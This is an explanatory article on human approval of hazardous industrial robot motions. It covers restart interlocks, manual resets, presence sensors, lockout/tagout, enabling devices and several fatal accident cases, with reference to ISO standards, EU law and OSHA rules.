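# Human approval of hazardous actions by industrial robots: who has the information to decide

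## Robot cells, control software and the points where a person approves

An industrial robot is a programmable machine that moves parts, tools or goods in a factory or warehouse. The safety standard ISO 10218-2 (International Organization for Standardization, 2025) defines it as a reprogrammable manipulator with three or more axes of motion, which can stand in one place or ride on a mobile platform. Most of its movements need no human decision, but a few do. A person starts the robot at the beginning of a shift, restarts it after a stop, moves it during a repair, or, from a desk in another building, chooses which parcel it should take next.

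The approver is the person whose action permits the robot to move. An exposed person is anyone wholly or partly in the danger zone, the space in which the moving robot or its load can injure someone. The approver is sometimes the exposed person but is often someone else. In that case, an approval protects the exposed person only if the approver knows, or can find out, what makes the movement dangerous.

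### The parts of a cell

A robot cell is the robot together with the equipment and guards around it. In a warehouse cell that empties containers of parcels, for example, a jointed arm stands on a base and has a gripper made of suction cups at its end. For other jobs, the arm would carry a welding torch or a drill instead. A conveyor carries the parcels away. Cameras point down into the container, and a vacuum sensor shows whether the gripper is holding anything.

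A fence with a gate surrounds the cell, and light curtains (rows of beams that detect an interruption) cover the openings for containers. The fence and curtains enclose the safeguarded space and keep people away from the danger zone or stop the robot when someone enters. The danger zone has no marked boundary. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) distinguishes between the maximum space, which is everything the arm, gripper and load could reach; the restricted space, to which limiting devices confine the arm; and the smaller operating space, which the program uses. A parcel that slips out of the gripper at speed can fly beyond the arm's reach, and OSHA lists flying loads among the ordinary hazards.

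Some cells have no fence. Instead, sensors slow the arm as a person approaches and stop it before contact, or the controls limit its force so that contact causes no injury. A mobile robot's danger zone moves with it.

Two sets of controls run the cell. The task software sets the robot's next action, including which parcel it picks up, how it grips the parcel and which path it takes to the conveyor. The safety control system is separate and fault-resistant, and it stops the robot or prevents it from starting. Each of its protective jobs, such as stopping the arm when the gate opens, is called a safety function. OSHA notes that the safety control system must meet stricter design and testing requirements than the rest of the controls.

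In the parcel cell, the safety control system receives a few simple signals (gate open, beam broken, speed too high) but no data about the parcel, while the task software has images of the parcel and may have no data about people. In *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*, Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo (2026) describe an advanced factory controller that workers can override, but that adjusts the work using only the states of the machine and workpiece. Their concern is worker fatigue, but a controller with those inputs would also have no data on where a worker stands.

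A safety standard such as ISO 10218-2 is a set of technical requirements that experts agree on and a standards body publishes. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A law binds everyone within its scope, and a public authority can enforce it.

### Automatic and manual mode

In automatic mode the robot runs its program at working speed with every safeguard active, and the operator should never have access to the hazard. Manual mode is for teaching the robot, adjusting it and doing repairs that need the power on. A trained person may then stand within reach of the arm. OSHA gives a speed limit of 250 millimetres per second, slow enough for someone to move out of the way. The person carries a portable control unit called a teach pendant, which usually has a built-in enabling device. This is a switch that permits motion only while the person holds it in its middle position,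 and stops the robot when they let go or clench their hand. Some of the safeguards used in automatic mode may be off, so the low speed and the switch have to protect the person instead.

OSHA cites Swedish and Japanese studies in which many robot accidents happened during installation, testing, programming and maintenance rather than normal operation. In these phases, people work within the arm's reach and decide for themselves when it moves. OSHA gives no accident rates, so we can't tell from its summary how much riskier an hour of repair is than an hour of production.

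### From fixed programs to learned models

For decades, the task software was a recording of the arm's movements. Another version of OSHA's robot chapter describes how a person moved the arm through the job while the controller stored the position of every axis 60 or more times a second, and how automatic mode then replayed the stored points. Someone who had watched a few cycles could predict where the arm would go next, but could still be surprised, because a program might contain a rare movement or call a second program with a different speed.

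In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) describe five steps in robot control, starting with fixed trajectories. The second step is programs that adjust themselves to sensor readings, and the third is solutions tailored to one problem on one machine. The fourth is broadly pretrained models that engineers can adapt to a new job with little work. Many of these are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and an instruction in ordinary words and directly output the robot's movements. The fifth step, a generalist that takes on an unfamiliar job from an instruction or a demonstration, is still a goal.

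Google DeepMind released one of these, Gemini Robotics 2.5, on 10 November 2026. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) presents it as the company's most capable model of the type. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a trial on production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, in which a humanoid robot took metal brackets from bulk bins and sorted them into containers in the order the line needed. A separate model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands, and the task succeeded 96% of the time. DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts or the pace. If the 96% rate applied to single picks, a cell making 300 picks an hour would fail about twelve times an hour, and a person or another system would have to deal with each failure.

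Success also depends heavily on the task. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), another Chinese report on the release, gives success rates of 93% for closing a toolbox lid and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. Soft packages are also hard to handle. *Drop-Then-Recovery* (2026) trained a model on about 600 human-guided grasps and had it move soft packages from a full container to a conveyor or into slots. The full model succeeded in 63% of attempts in one setting and 75% in another. Without the container, the rate was 60%.

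Kube and colleagues checked 324 such models against 149 industrial criteria and found that even the best met only a fraction of them. Their survey predates the Mercedes-Benz trial, and a language model did much of the grading, which the researchers validated against expert judgements. Still, the criteria include safety and integration with other equipment, and a high success rate at sorting brackets does not demonstrate either.

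The larger change for an approver is that there is no recorded motion to check beforehand, because a learned model computes each motion from what the cameras show at that moment. In *Integration of Vision-Language-Action Control for Autonomous Forklift Unloading with Limited Real-World Data* (2026), a model drove a 1/14-scale forklift through an unloading job using images and an instruction in everyday language. Nobody had to type in numeric targets, which saved labour but also removed numbers that a person could have checked before the forklift moved.

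### One picking cell through a shift

At six in the morning, an operator walks round the parcel cell, sees nobody inside, shuts the gate and presses start. Pressing start is the first approval of the day, and it puts the arm into automatic mode.

Around eight o'clock, a parcel gets stuck between the conveyor and the frame. The operator opens the gate, the safety control system stops the arm, and the operator goes in and pulls the parcel free. The operator then leaves, shuts the gate and performs a manual reset, a deliberate action that clears the safety stop but does not itself cause motion. The operator then gives a separate start command.

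At ten o'clock the gripper is picking off-centre. A technician switches the cell to manual mode, goes in with the pendant and moves the arm a little at a time while watching the suction cups up close. The person approving each movement is therefore also the person exposed to it. While the technician is inside, nobody else should be able to move the arm, a principle OSHA calls single point of control.

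After lunch the cameras show two flat grey bags, one partly over the other, and the task software cannot choose a grasp. Such a case is called an exception. The software sends a request to a remote supervisor who watches several sites on a screen. A request is a message asking a person to approve, correct or stop a proposed action. The supervisor marks a point on the upper bag, and the arm reaches for that point.

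A software fault stops a robot arm halfway to the conveyor. No gate has opened and nothing has broken a light beam, so there is no safety stop to clear. From the desk, the supervisor commands the arm to return to its home position and try again.

### Five kinds of information

Each of these approvals may depend on whether anyone is in the danger zone, what the robot will do next, the condition of the load and surroundings, whether the safeguards work, and how bad each possible outcome would be.

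The person approving a restart may not know whether anyone is inside the cell. A fence can hide a crouching colleague, and OSHA warns that people in a hurry to resume production can overlook where their co-workers are. In one accident it describes, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a photobeam while the cell was in automatic mode. Cleaning it triggered the signal to resume, and the robot moved without anyone's approval and struck the worker.

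In another of OSHA's cases, a robot hit a worker during programming. OSHA lists several possible causes, including that the worker did not know the program and so did not know the robot's next motion. Even a person who chooses the motion can get it wrong. If the arm hangs from above, a command to move left may send it to the worker's right.

Problems with the load or surroundings include a torn bag, a weak suction seal or a jammed conveyor. Cameras and gripper sensors detect some of these, and a person standing nearby notices more. The contents of a sealed parcel may be known only to whoever packed it.

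People often cannot tell by looking whether the safeguards work. A missing fence panel is easy to see, but a speed or force limit is a setting in the controls. OSHA suggests that employers compare checksums, short codes computed from the safety settings, to see quickly whether anyone has changed the settings since the last inspection. This comparison does not check whether the settings suit the parcels the cell now handles.

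Judging how severe the harm could be takes a different kind of knowledge, because it concerns events that have not happened. ISO gives the example of a small hot metal bolt, which is more dangerous than a large box of paper tissues. These judgements belong in the risk assessment, which the integrator (the company that assembles the cell) completes before the cell goes into use and passes to the employer. OSHA calls for a separate assessment even for identical robots in the same plant, because one may stand beside a wall, where it could crush someone, and another beside a walkway.

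The entries below show roughly who or what has the information in an ordinary parcel cell. Some would be different if the cell had a camera on its floor or a well-trained supervisor.

| Approval point | Anyone in the danger zone? | Next motion | Load and surroundings | Safeguards working? | How bad the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of shift | Operator, where the view is clear | Operator, if the program is fixed; otherwise task software, moments before | Operator, by looking | Safety control system for faults it can detect; maintenance staff for the rest | Integrator and employer, in the risk assessment |
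| Restart after a jam | Operator for their own position; perhaps nobody for a colleague's | As at start, though the arm resumes from an unusual position | Operator, who has just handled the parcel | As at start | Employer; operator from training |
| Motion during repair | Technician, who is inside | Technician, who commands it | Technician, at close range | Technician in part; some safeguards are off | Technician, from training and experience |
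| Doubtful grasp | Safety control system, through gate and curtains | Task software; supervisor if the request displays it | Supervisor for what the image shows; gripper sensors for the seal; perhaps nobody for the contents | Safety control system and site staff | Employer; supervisor only if someone has passed it on |
| Remote command | People on site; safety control system within its sensors' range | Task software, once it has computed the path | People on site; supervisor within the camera's view | Safety control system and site staff | Employer; supervisor only if someone has passed it on |

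The technician comes closest to having all the information needed to decide, and is also the person the arm would hit. The remote supervisor starts with the least information and depends on what others send.

### Acting first and watching

In the parcel cell, a person has to press start, hold the switch or answer the request before the arm moves. In other arrangements, the robot carries on while a person watches and may step in with an override, a command that stops or replaces what the robot is doing. Both are called "human in the loop", and Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to this loose usage in *Humanwashing*. They call a typical definition, human input "at some level", too vague to mean much in practice; it lets a supplier suggest safety without specifying what the person does. The variant "on the loop" usually means that a person could intervene but need not.

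They criticise the loop metaphor as applied to AI decision systems in fields such as healthcare and finance, where they see no loop at all. They accept that robot control has a real loop, since sensor readings flow in, instructions flow back to the motors, and a person can be placed on that path. Their complaint about vagueness therefore applies to a robot cell, but their complaint about the metaphor does not. They offer a good test for resolving the vagueness, which is to ask whether the machine acts unless someone halts it or waits for a positive instruction.

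When the approver is away, a robot that waits for an instruction stands idle, which costs money, while a robot that acts unless halted keeps moving. A person can still press the approval button out of habit, but a robot that waits at least does no harm while nobody is there. The doubtful grasp could fall into either category, depending on what the software does when a request goes unanswered. If the request lapses after thirty seconds and the software then goes ahead with its best guess, the supervisor is on the loop, even if the button on the screen reads "approve".

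*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from standards, regulations and research, and puts the supply of information and control in separate categories. It lists authorising a restart after a failure under control, and status data from the robot under information. A designer can therefore fully satisfy a requirement for human authorisation by providing a button, without giving the person any information on which to base the decision.

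## Restarting a stopped robot

When the operator of the parcel cell cleared the jam at eight o'clock, the restart took six steps: a safety stop, entry, exit, closing the gate, a manual reset and a separate start command. The danger is that somebody is still inside the cell when the robot restarts. The approver may be unable to see them, and the controls often have no data about them.

### From the safety stop to the start command

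Opening the gate operates a switch, and the safety control system stops the arm. At that point, the signal from the switch is a reasonable indication that someone is going in, since a gate seldom opens for any other reason. But the signal is the same whether one person enters or three, and it does not change as they come out.

When the operator leaves and shuts the gate, the switch signals that it is closed. If that signal alone could restart the arm, the arm could start while someone who had pulled the gate shut behind them was still inside the cell. The safety control system therefore keeps the robot stopped after the gate closes, a function called a restart interlock. The controls accept a start command only after the operator performs a manual reset.

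A person has to establish that everyone has come out before pressing the reset button, because the switch can only detect that someone may have gone in. The button sends the controls the same signal even if the person pressing it is mistaken.

Keeping the reset separate from the start has practical advantages. The reset button can go beside the gate, where the view is best, while the start button stays on the operator's production panel. A start button that has jammed or been pressed too early has no effect while the stop is in force. Anyone inside also has a little longer before the arm moves. Much of this is lost if one person presses both buttons in quick succession after a single glance through the fence.

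### Conditions for a manual reset

ISO 13849-1, the general standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, sets conditions for a manual reset. The ones below follow the wording of the edition that ISO replaced in 2023, so a designer should take the exact terms from the current text. After a safeguard has stopped the machine, the stop must last until it is safe to restart. The risk assessment determines whether ending the stop takes a manual reset. Where it does:

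- The reset has its own hand-operated device, which is part of the safety control system.
- It works only if all the safety functions and safeguards are operative.
- It takes a deliberate action and only allows the controls to accept a separate start command.
- The controls respond when the person releases the button, so a button that has jammed or that someone has taped down cannot reset the cell.
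- The reset circuit is reliable enough not to weaken the safety function that it resets.
- The button is outside the danger zone, in a safe position with a good view for checking that nobody is in the zone.

A designer can build all of these into the cell, but the last one still depends on the approver. A good position lets the approver look, but the button works even if they don't. The view can also get worse after the inspection, for instance when someone stacks pallets against the fence.

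The safeguarded space is larger than the danger zone, so a person can be inside the fence but beyond the arm's reach when the robot is reset. They can walk into the danger zone a few seconds later without passing any gate. The approver therefore needs to check everything inside the fence, not just the area around the arm.

If the person at the reset button can't see the whole danger zone, the standard requires a special reset procedure. It suggests a second reset button inside the zone, which someone has to press before the button outside will work.

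ISO 10218-2, the standard for robot cells, has a clause on restart interlocks and resets, another on preventing people from becoming trapped in the safeguarded space, and an annex on how to build the reset functions. Where it differs from a general standard such as ISO 13849-1, ISO 10218-2 takes precedence for machines built to it.

### The three-part rule in European law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), addresses the same problem as the reset conditions in its design requirements (Annex III, section 1.2.2), but gives the maker a choice. Either the operator must be able to make sure from each control position that nobody is in the danger zones, or the controls must prevent the machine from starting while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give an audible or visible warning before it starts, and the people exposed must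 have time to leave or prevent the start.

Each option relies on a different party having the information:

| What the maker provides | Who or what must detect the danger | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A view of the danger zones | The approver, who must know that the zones are empty | The approver does not look, or relies on memory |
| Controls that block the start | Sensors in the safety control system | A person stands where no sensor reaches |
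| A warning before the start | The exposed person, who must realise that the machine is about to move | The person does not notice the warning or cannot get out in time |

The requirement covers the view "from each control position", so in a large cell, a second start panel at the far end of the conveyor needs an adequate view of its own, however good the view from the main panel is. The European Union also requires that using one control position lock out the others, except for their stop controls, so that two people at different panels cannot give conflicting start commands.

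A view or a start block depends on information about the exposed person reaching whoever or whatever permits the start. A warning instead alerts the exposed person that the arm is about to move. It works even when nobody else remembers that they are there, but it leaves them to get themselves out of danger. They may be lying under the arm with a torch and a spanner in a noisy hall, with only a few seconds to understand the signal and get clear. That is a good reason for the Regulation to allow a warning only where the other two options are unavailable.

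The same annex also requires control systems to be designed so that reasonably foreseeable human errors during operation do not lead to hazardous situations, which makes it harder for a maker to rely on the operator's view alone. Wrongly thinking that a colleague has left the cell is clearly a foreseeable error, and OSHA warns of it. Yet section 1.2.2 accepts the operator's view as a sufficient solution, which would make little sense if every lapse of attention had to be harmless. The two provisions fit together best if the view is enough where one look covers the whole zone, but not where the approver has to remember who went in.

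### When a robot may restart by itself

By default, Section 1.2.3 of the Regulation allows a machine to start only when someone deliberately operates a control provided for that purpose. The same rule applies to restarting after a stoppage, whatever the cause. Under a separate provision, the machine must not start unexpectedly when power returns after a cut.

As an exception, a machine in automatic mode may start or restart without human intervention if this does not lead to a hazardous situation. A robot arm that has run out of parcels can wait with the gate shut and resume when the next parcel arrives; having someone press a button each time would be pointless. Automatic restart can also be safe at a small opening protected by a light curtain, if a person can reach in but cannot climb through. The person's arm breaks the beams the whole time it is inside, so a clear curtain means that nobody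 is reaching in.

At a larger opening, a person can walk through the same curtain, and once the beams clear behind them, its signal is the same as if no one had entered. An automatic restart would then start the robot with the person inside, so the cell needs a manual reset or a sensor that covers the space beyond the curtain.

Automatic restart is also dangerous because a robot that looks stopped may only be waiting for a production signal, and a person working inside can trigger that signal by accident. In OSHA's photobeam case, cleaning a reflector triggered a resume signal. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) describes another case, in a storage system that used a light beam to detect boxes ready for collection. A worker stepped onto a conveyor and apparently broke the beam with a foot, signaling that a box had arrived. A robotic platform weighing about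 300 pounds (136 kilograms) then came down and struck the worker in the head.

An accident report from Michigan State University describes a similar death at a press. A worker was cleaning the robot's sensors while it was in automatic mode. As he handled a sensor connector, the arm moved forward, struck him in the back and pushed him into the open press. A key system was meant to prevent this by requiring someone to put a key back into the control panel and reset the robot there before it could be reactivated. The system was faulty because people could open the gate without first taking the key out of the panel, and the gate had no interlock of its own. Someone could therefore go in while the robot was still in automatic mode, and the arm could move without any further approval.

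In June 2016, a 20-year-old worker at a car-parts plant in Alabama entered a robotic station to clear a sensor fault after the assembly line had stopped. *OSHA Cites Alabama Plant for Hazards After Robotic Machine Kills Woman* (Claims Journal, 2016) quotes OSHA as saying that the robot "restarted abruptly" and crushed her. OSHA did not identify what triggered the restart in that statement, but it found that the company had no procedures to prevent machinery from starting during maintenance. It announced 23 violations in all.

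The exception for automatic restart can therefore apply only while the cell is closed and empty. Once someone has gone in, a signal from a box sensor must not be enough to move the arm.

### What the approvers and sensors registered in four accidents

On 21 September 2026, a robot that stacks goods on pallets crushed a contractor in his forties at the Ottogi SF food plant in Goseong, South Korea. He died four days later. 뉴스토마토's *오뚜기SF 공장서 도급업체 노동자 끼임 사고…나흘만에 숨져* (2026) reports the sequence from the company's official disclosure. Two workers went into the work area to check a fault. After the check, one came out and pressed the reset button, believing the other had come out too. The robot restarted and caught the other man between its arm and a pallet.

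The approver knew that the check was over and that he himself was outside, but he only assumed where his colleague was. The colleague knew his own location, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that he knew about the reset. The accounts mention no sensor that could have detected the colleague.

The reports differ on what the worker was doing. According to 서울신문's *[속보] 로봇에 압착된 40대 작업자 끝내 숨져… 식품 제조공장서 점검 중 사고* (2026), he had gone underneath the robot to inspect it. 설 (2026) reports in *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망* that he was tidying goods on the pallet during a loading test, after the workers had been told to leave. If the second account is right, the end of the repair was a poor sign that everyone had finished work. Whoever tells workers to leave also doesn't learn whether they have left until they answer or come out.

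최 (2026), in *오뚜기 계열사 끼임사고..안전조치 미흡 정황*, reported on 30 September that the labour ministry had found that nobody had locked and tagged the controls, as a repair or inspection requires, and that the dead man's usual job was driving a forklift. The police and the ministry were then still investigating why he was working on the robot. If he had put his own lock on the controls, the approver could not have restarted the robot without him. The company's disclosure mentions only the reset, so it is unclear whether the approver also gave a separate start command. If the reset alone moved the arm, the cell lacked the separation between reset and start that ISO 13849-1 requires, and the man lost any extra time a second step would have given him.

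SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* describes a similar accident in December 2024. An 18-year-old went into a robot enclosure to clean a sensor, and the sensors at the entrance stopped the robot. A coworker, unaware that anyone was inside, then reset the machine from the control panel, and the restart killed the 18-year-old. The entrance sensors had detected him going in but did not monitor whether he was still inside.

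On 5 February 2019, a US worker looking for a fault in a laser entered the machine and closed its interlocked door from the inside. The robot arm struck the worker and ruptured their intestines. The only account we have is *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, an entry in The Machine Record's public register of robot accidents, which gives OSHA's investigation record 113677.015 as its only source. It contains no more detail than this, so we can't tell who or what started the arm, or whether the machine needed a reset. The door switch could not distinguish between a door closed on an empty machine and a door closed on a person. If closing the door was enough to restart the machine, the worker unknowingly gave the approval. If somebody outside pressed a button, that person faced a closed door, which looks like good evidence that the machine is empty.

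A 63-year-old US worker died on 29 March 2018 after telling an operator to restart the equipment in a cell with three robots. The worker had entered the cell to adjust a sensor and wanted to watch the equipment run to confirm the repair. The worker watched two complete cycles without incident, then entered the area of one of the robots during the third. The robot came down on the worker's head and pushed it onto a jig, a frame for holding parts, and a probe on the jig pierced the worker's skull. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* attributes the account to OSHA's record 104653.015.

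In this case, the operator had better information than the approver in Goseong, because the request came directly from the person most at risk, who knew about the restart and had seen how the robots moved. But the operator's information applied to only one moment, and the robots kept moving long after it. Nobody separately approved the third cycle or had any reason to.

The account does not specify whether the worker was outside the fence during the first two cycles. If the worker was outside and went back in through a gate, a working interlock should have stopped the robots, which would suggest that it was missing, defective or bypassed. If the worker had stayed inside to watch, no gate interlock would have been triggered, and the operator had started the cell with someone inside, which automatic mode is not meant to allow. A better view from the reset button would have helped only in the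 second case, while a sensor that kept monitoring the floor around the robots after the start could have helped in both.

### Ways to find people the approver cannot see

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft of the standard ISO 12895, addresses this problem. It covers whole body access, which exists where a person can get completely into the safeguarded space. The draft gives criteria for deciding whether such access exists and a method for choosing countermeasures. It considers people who get over, around, through or under the fence, as well as people who remain undetected behind a light curtain or an interlocked gate. Voting on the draft closed in May 2025, and publication was planned for 20 September 2026.

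Climbing over the fence is easy to overlook as a way in, because it opens no gate and triggers no safety stop. A CDC report describes a 29-year-old man in the United States who climbed onto a guard of an injection-moulding machine in 2001, apparently to look for tools he had left inside. He leaned over with his head beneath the frame of the machine's robot, which cycled and crushed him. Placing the reset button where the operator could see the whole area would not have prevented this, because nobody had to press it for the robot to move.

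The draft's first group of measures removes the need to search for people. A designer can make the openings smaller, remove the places where someone could go unnoticed, or fill the free floor with obstacles so that there is nowhere to stand. These measures do not depend on anyone's attention, but they are hard to use in a cell that people must enter several times a day to clear jams.

Presence sensors are another option. A laser scanner sweeps a flat beam a little above the floor, and the safety control system prevents a reset while anything interrupts it. Pressure-sensitive mats do the same by detecting weight. The controls then get their information directly from the danger zone rather than from the approver's memory. But sensors also have blind spots. A cabinet hides what is behind it from a scanner just as it does from a person, and the beam passes below anyone who has climbed onto a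 conveyor or pallet.

The draft also covers sequential resets with a time limit, the two-button procedure that ISO 13849-1 suggests. The approver presses a button at the blind spot, walks out, shuts the gate and presses a second button outside before the time runs out. The approver therefore has to go to the place they could not see from the gate. Pressing the inner button starts nothing, so it can be in the danger zone as long as the outer button is in a safe position.

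Other clauses cover devices that block the reset, warnings before a start, and ways for people inside to get out. A personal lock or key can block a reset, which gives the decision to the person who would get hurt.

The draft has no separate clause on cameras. A camera pointed at the hidden area can help the operator make sure that nobody is there, which is the first option in the Machinery Regulation. But it does not replace a sensor, because the approver still has to look at the screen and judge whether anyone is there, even if the person is crouching in poor light. An ordinary camera is also not part of the safety control system, so if the picture freezes on an empty floor, the approver sees an empty floor and nothing blocks the reset.

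The draft standard does not cover machines built before its publication, according to a German summary of its scope. Older cells could therefore keep their single reset button unless a law, an inspector or the employer requires more.

### A worked example: the hidden corner

Suppose a palletising cell measures six metres by four, with the gate and reset button at one corner. At the opposite corner, a control cabinet hides a patch of floor about the size of a door. The way out from there is seven metres long and goes round a conveyor. An operator and a colleague go in to clear a jam. The operator comes out while the colleague is still kneeling behind the cabinet to pick up a broken strap.

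With a single reset button, the operator can look through the fence, see nobody, press reset and then start, and set the arm moving while someone is behind the cabinet. The operator has checked as well as the button's position allows. The view from there does not meet the condition in ISO 13849-1 or the first option in the Regulation, even on the thousands of restarts when nobody is behind the cabinet.

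Adding a warning would help only if it lasted long enough. The colleague might need nine seconds: two to react, two to stand up and five to walk seven metres. A five-second siren would end just after they started walking. A stop button behind the cabinet would work better, because they could reach it in perhaps three seconds.

With a second reset button behind the cabinet, the operator would have to walk there to press it and would find the colleague. The operator would then have a limited time to leave the cell and press the outer button. Walking back at a normal pace takes five seconds, shutting the gate two and pressing the outer button one, so a limit of twelve seconds leaves some margin. With a limit of sixty seconds, the operator could press the inner button, stop at the gate to answer a question, and reset the cell after the colleague had gone back in for a glove.

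Even the short limit can fail. If the operator calls from the gate for the colleague to press the inner button, the colleague can do so without getting up. The operator then shuts the gate and completes the sequence with the colleague still behind the cabinet. The two signals show that someone was at the inner button less than twelve seconds ago, but not that this person has left or was the one who pressed the outer button.

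A laser scanner would block the reset in that case if the installer has mounted it where its beam reaches behind the cabinet. It would also block the reset if a third person entered while the operator was walking out. But it could miss a colleague who had stepped up onto the conveyor frame, and it would block the reset when a fallen carton lay on the floor. Someone would then have to go back in and pick it up, and if that happens ten times a shift, people will start looking for ways to switch the scanner off.

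| Where the second person is | Single reset button | Two buttons, twelve-second limit | Presence sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kneeling behind the cabinet | Restart possible | Operator finds them, unless they press the inner button themselves | Reset blocked |
| Goes behind the cabinet as the operator is leaving | Restart possible if the operator does not notice | Restart possible if the operator does not notice | Reset blocked |
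| Standing on the conveyor frame, in view of the gate | Operator can see them by looking | Operator can see them by looking | May go undetected |
| Enters through the gate after the start | Gate interlock stops the arm | Gate interlock stops the arm | Gate interlock stops the arm; so does the sensor, if it stays active |

For this cell, the best arrangement is a scanner that covers the floor and the hidden corner, and a reset button at the gate. The scanner detects anyone hidden from the operator, who can in turn see a person standing above the scanner's beam. If a scanner is too expensive, moving the cabinet outside the fence would remove the hidden corner.

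## Controls held by the person in danger

A technician who switches off a robot's power, padlocks the switch and keeps the only key can work out of sight behind a control cabinet without relying on anyone else to know they are there. If someone at the gate presses reset and start by mistake, the arm will not move. Because the exposed person can prevent a restart, it matters much less what the approver can see.

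When a robot is off, technicians can use padlocks and trapped keys to keep it from being started. For work that needs the robot powered, such as teaching it a new position, the technician holds a switch that can stop it.

### The death of Robert Williams

Robert Williams apparently had no such control at Ford's Flat Rock plant in Michigan, where he died in January 1979 at 25. The plant stored parts in a tall rack, and one-ton robotic vehicles fetched them. According to *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026), the automated inventory system had a problem and Williams had to collect parts by hand. He climbed to the third level, where the arm of a still-running vehicle crushed him from behind. Half an hour passed before anyone found him.

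The accounts disagree on why Williams went in. Sullivan, a judge in a later appeal, wrote that he was investigating a malfunction in the store, while Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* mentions only that the robot was too slow. In 1983 a jury ordered the division of Litton Industries that made the robot to pay his family $10 million (The Michigan Daily, 1983). The family had argued that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise.

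A padlock on the power supply would have kept the vehicle still while Williams was up there, even if nobody else knew where he was.

### Lockout, step by step

Ten years later, OSHA's *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout)* (1989) made locks the normal method in US factories. The rule, 29 CFR 1910.147, requires lockout on equipment designed to take a lock, unless the employer can demonstrate that warning tags would protect workers fully. It covers servicing and maintenance, which include setting up, cleaning and clearing jams. The current text, OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, prescribes the order of the steps. For a technician replacing a hose on the parcel robot, they would be:

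1. Find out what kinds of energy the cell contains, how much of each, and how to control them. Here they are the electricity for the motors, the compressed air for the gripper and the weight of the raised arm.
2. Shut the robot down in the normal way.
3. Open the main electrical switch and close the air valve.
4. Put a personal lock on each of them.
5. Let out the trapped air, and lower the arm or prop it up.
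6. Check that the energy really is off, for instance by trying to start the robot.

The lock has to go on a device that physically interrupts the energy, such as a circuit breaker or a valve. Push buttons and selector switches do not qualify, because they only send a signal to the controls, and a fault in the controls could still start the robot.

The technician needs to know about every source of energy that could move something in the danger zone, including gravity, which is easy to forget. Nobody else needs to know where the technician is. In *Argent International, Inc. v Michigan Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (Michigan Court of Appeals, 2026), a roller bar on a press had dropped about six inches onto an operator's arm. The employer argued that gravity was not an energy source under the rule, which does not list it. The court disagreed because the rule's definition ends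 with "or other energy". A raised robot arm could also fall with its power off if its brake were worn.

Before the power comes back on, someone must check that everyone is out of the area or in a safe position. Each worker then removes their own lock. A mistake in the check matters less than it does with a reset button, because the lock of anyone still working keeps the power off.

As an exception, the employer may remove the lock of a worker who has gone home with the key, but only under a documented procedure that is as safe as having the worker remove it. The employer must verify that the worker is not on the premises, make all reasonable efforts to reach them, and make sure they know about the removal before they start work again. This step again depends on someone else knowing where the worker is. If a supervisor relies on a clocking-out record that is wrong, the worker is in the same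 position as the man in Goseong.

A tag gives the worker no veto. It has the worker's name and a warning such as "Do Not Start", but anyone can still turn the switch. OSHA requires employers who use tags to teach employees about the tags' limits, including the false sense of security they can create.

### Group work and shift changes

Six technicians on a large cell with four isolating switches would need twenty-four locks if each person locked each switch. A lockbox reduces this to ten. One technician locks the four switches and puts the keys in the box, and each of the six then puts a personal lock on the lid. The power stays off until all six have removed their locks.

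The rule makes one authorised employee responsible for the group and requires a way for that person to find out who is still exposed. The number of locks on the box shows only how many people attached one. If six technicians have locked the box and a seventh person steps in to hold a torch without adding a lock, the six locks happen to protect that person, but only until the technicians finish and remove them. The box can then be opened while the seventh person is still in the danger area.

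A shift change can leave a similar gap. If the outgoing technician removes a lock at two o'clock and the incoming one arrives at five past, anyone can start a half-repaired robot in those five minutes. The rule requires an orderly transfer with no break in protection. The simplest way is for the incoming technician to add a lock before the outgoing one removes theirs. When contractors do the work, the rule requires the contractor and the site's employer to tell each other their lockout procedures.

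### Trapped keys

A trapped-key system builds part of this sequence into the locks. In a typical version, the robot runs in automatic mode only while a key is turned in its control panel. The worker takes out this panel key, which stops the robot, and turns it in a lock at the gate. The lock holds the panel key and releases a personal key, which the worker carries inside. Nobody can get the panel key out until the personal key is back in its lock. For a group, the gate can have several personal keys, and it releases the panel key only when all of them are back.

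This is quicker than finding and locking every switch, and it prevents anyone from opening the gate while the robot is running. But a second worker can follow the first through the open gate without taking a key, and a duplicate panel key defeats the system.

Removing a panel key does not always cut a robot's power. At the Michigan press where a robot arm killed a foreman who was cleaning sensors, taking out the key put the robot into manual mode but did not disconnect its power, according to Michigan State University. The key worked as a selector switch, which the US rule does not accept as a way of isolating energy. The foreman did not need a key to enter, because he walked in past the end of the control panel, where there was no barrier. The state regulator cited the employer for having no interlocked gate, no adequate lockout procedures and no training in them.

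### Moving the robot with someone inside

Some repairs require the robot to move. For tests under power, the US rule requires workers to clear away their tools, get everyone out, remove the locks and switch the robot on. If the repair is not finished, they switch it off and lock it again. This works for a test that someone can watch through the fence, but not for the technician in the parcel cell, who has to watch the suction cups from close up.

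That technician relies on the enabling device on the pendant. It has three positions so that the robot stops whether a startled person lets go or clenches. An ordinary hold-down switch stops the robot only when released, so a technician who clenched it would keep the robot moving while the arm pressed them against the frame.

The enabling device only permits motion. To move the arm, the technician must also hold down a direction key on the pendant. This key is a sustained-action control, so releasing it stops the arm even if the technician's other hand has frozen around the enabling device. A technician with a tired hand can defeat an enabling device by wedging or tying it in the middle position. The robot can then move while nobody is holding the device.

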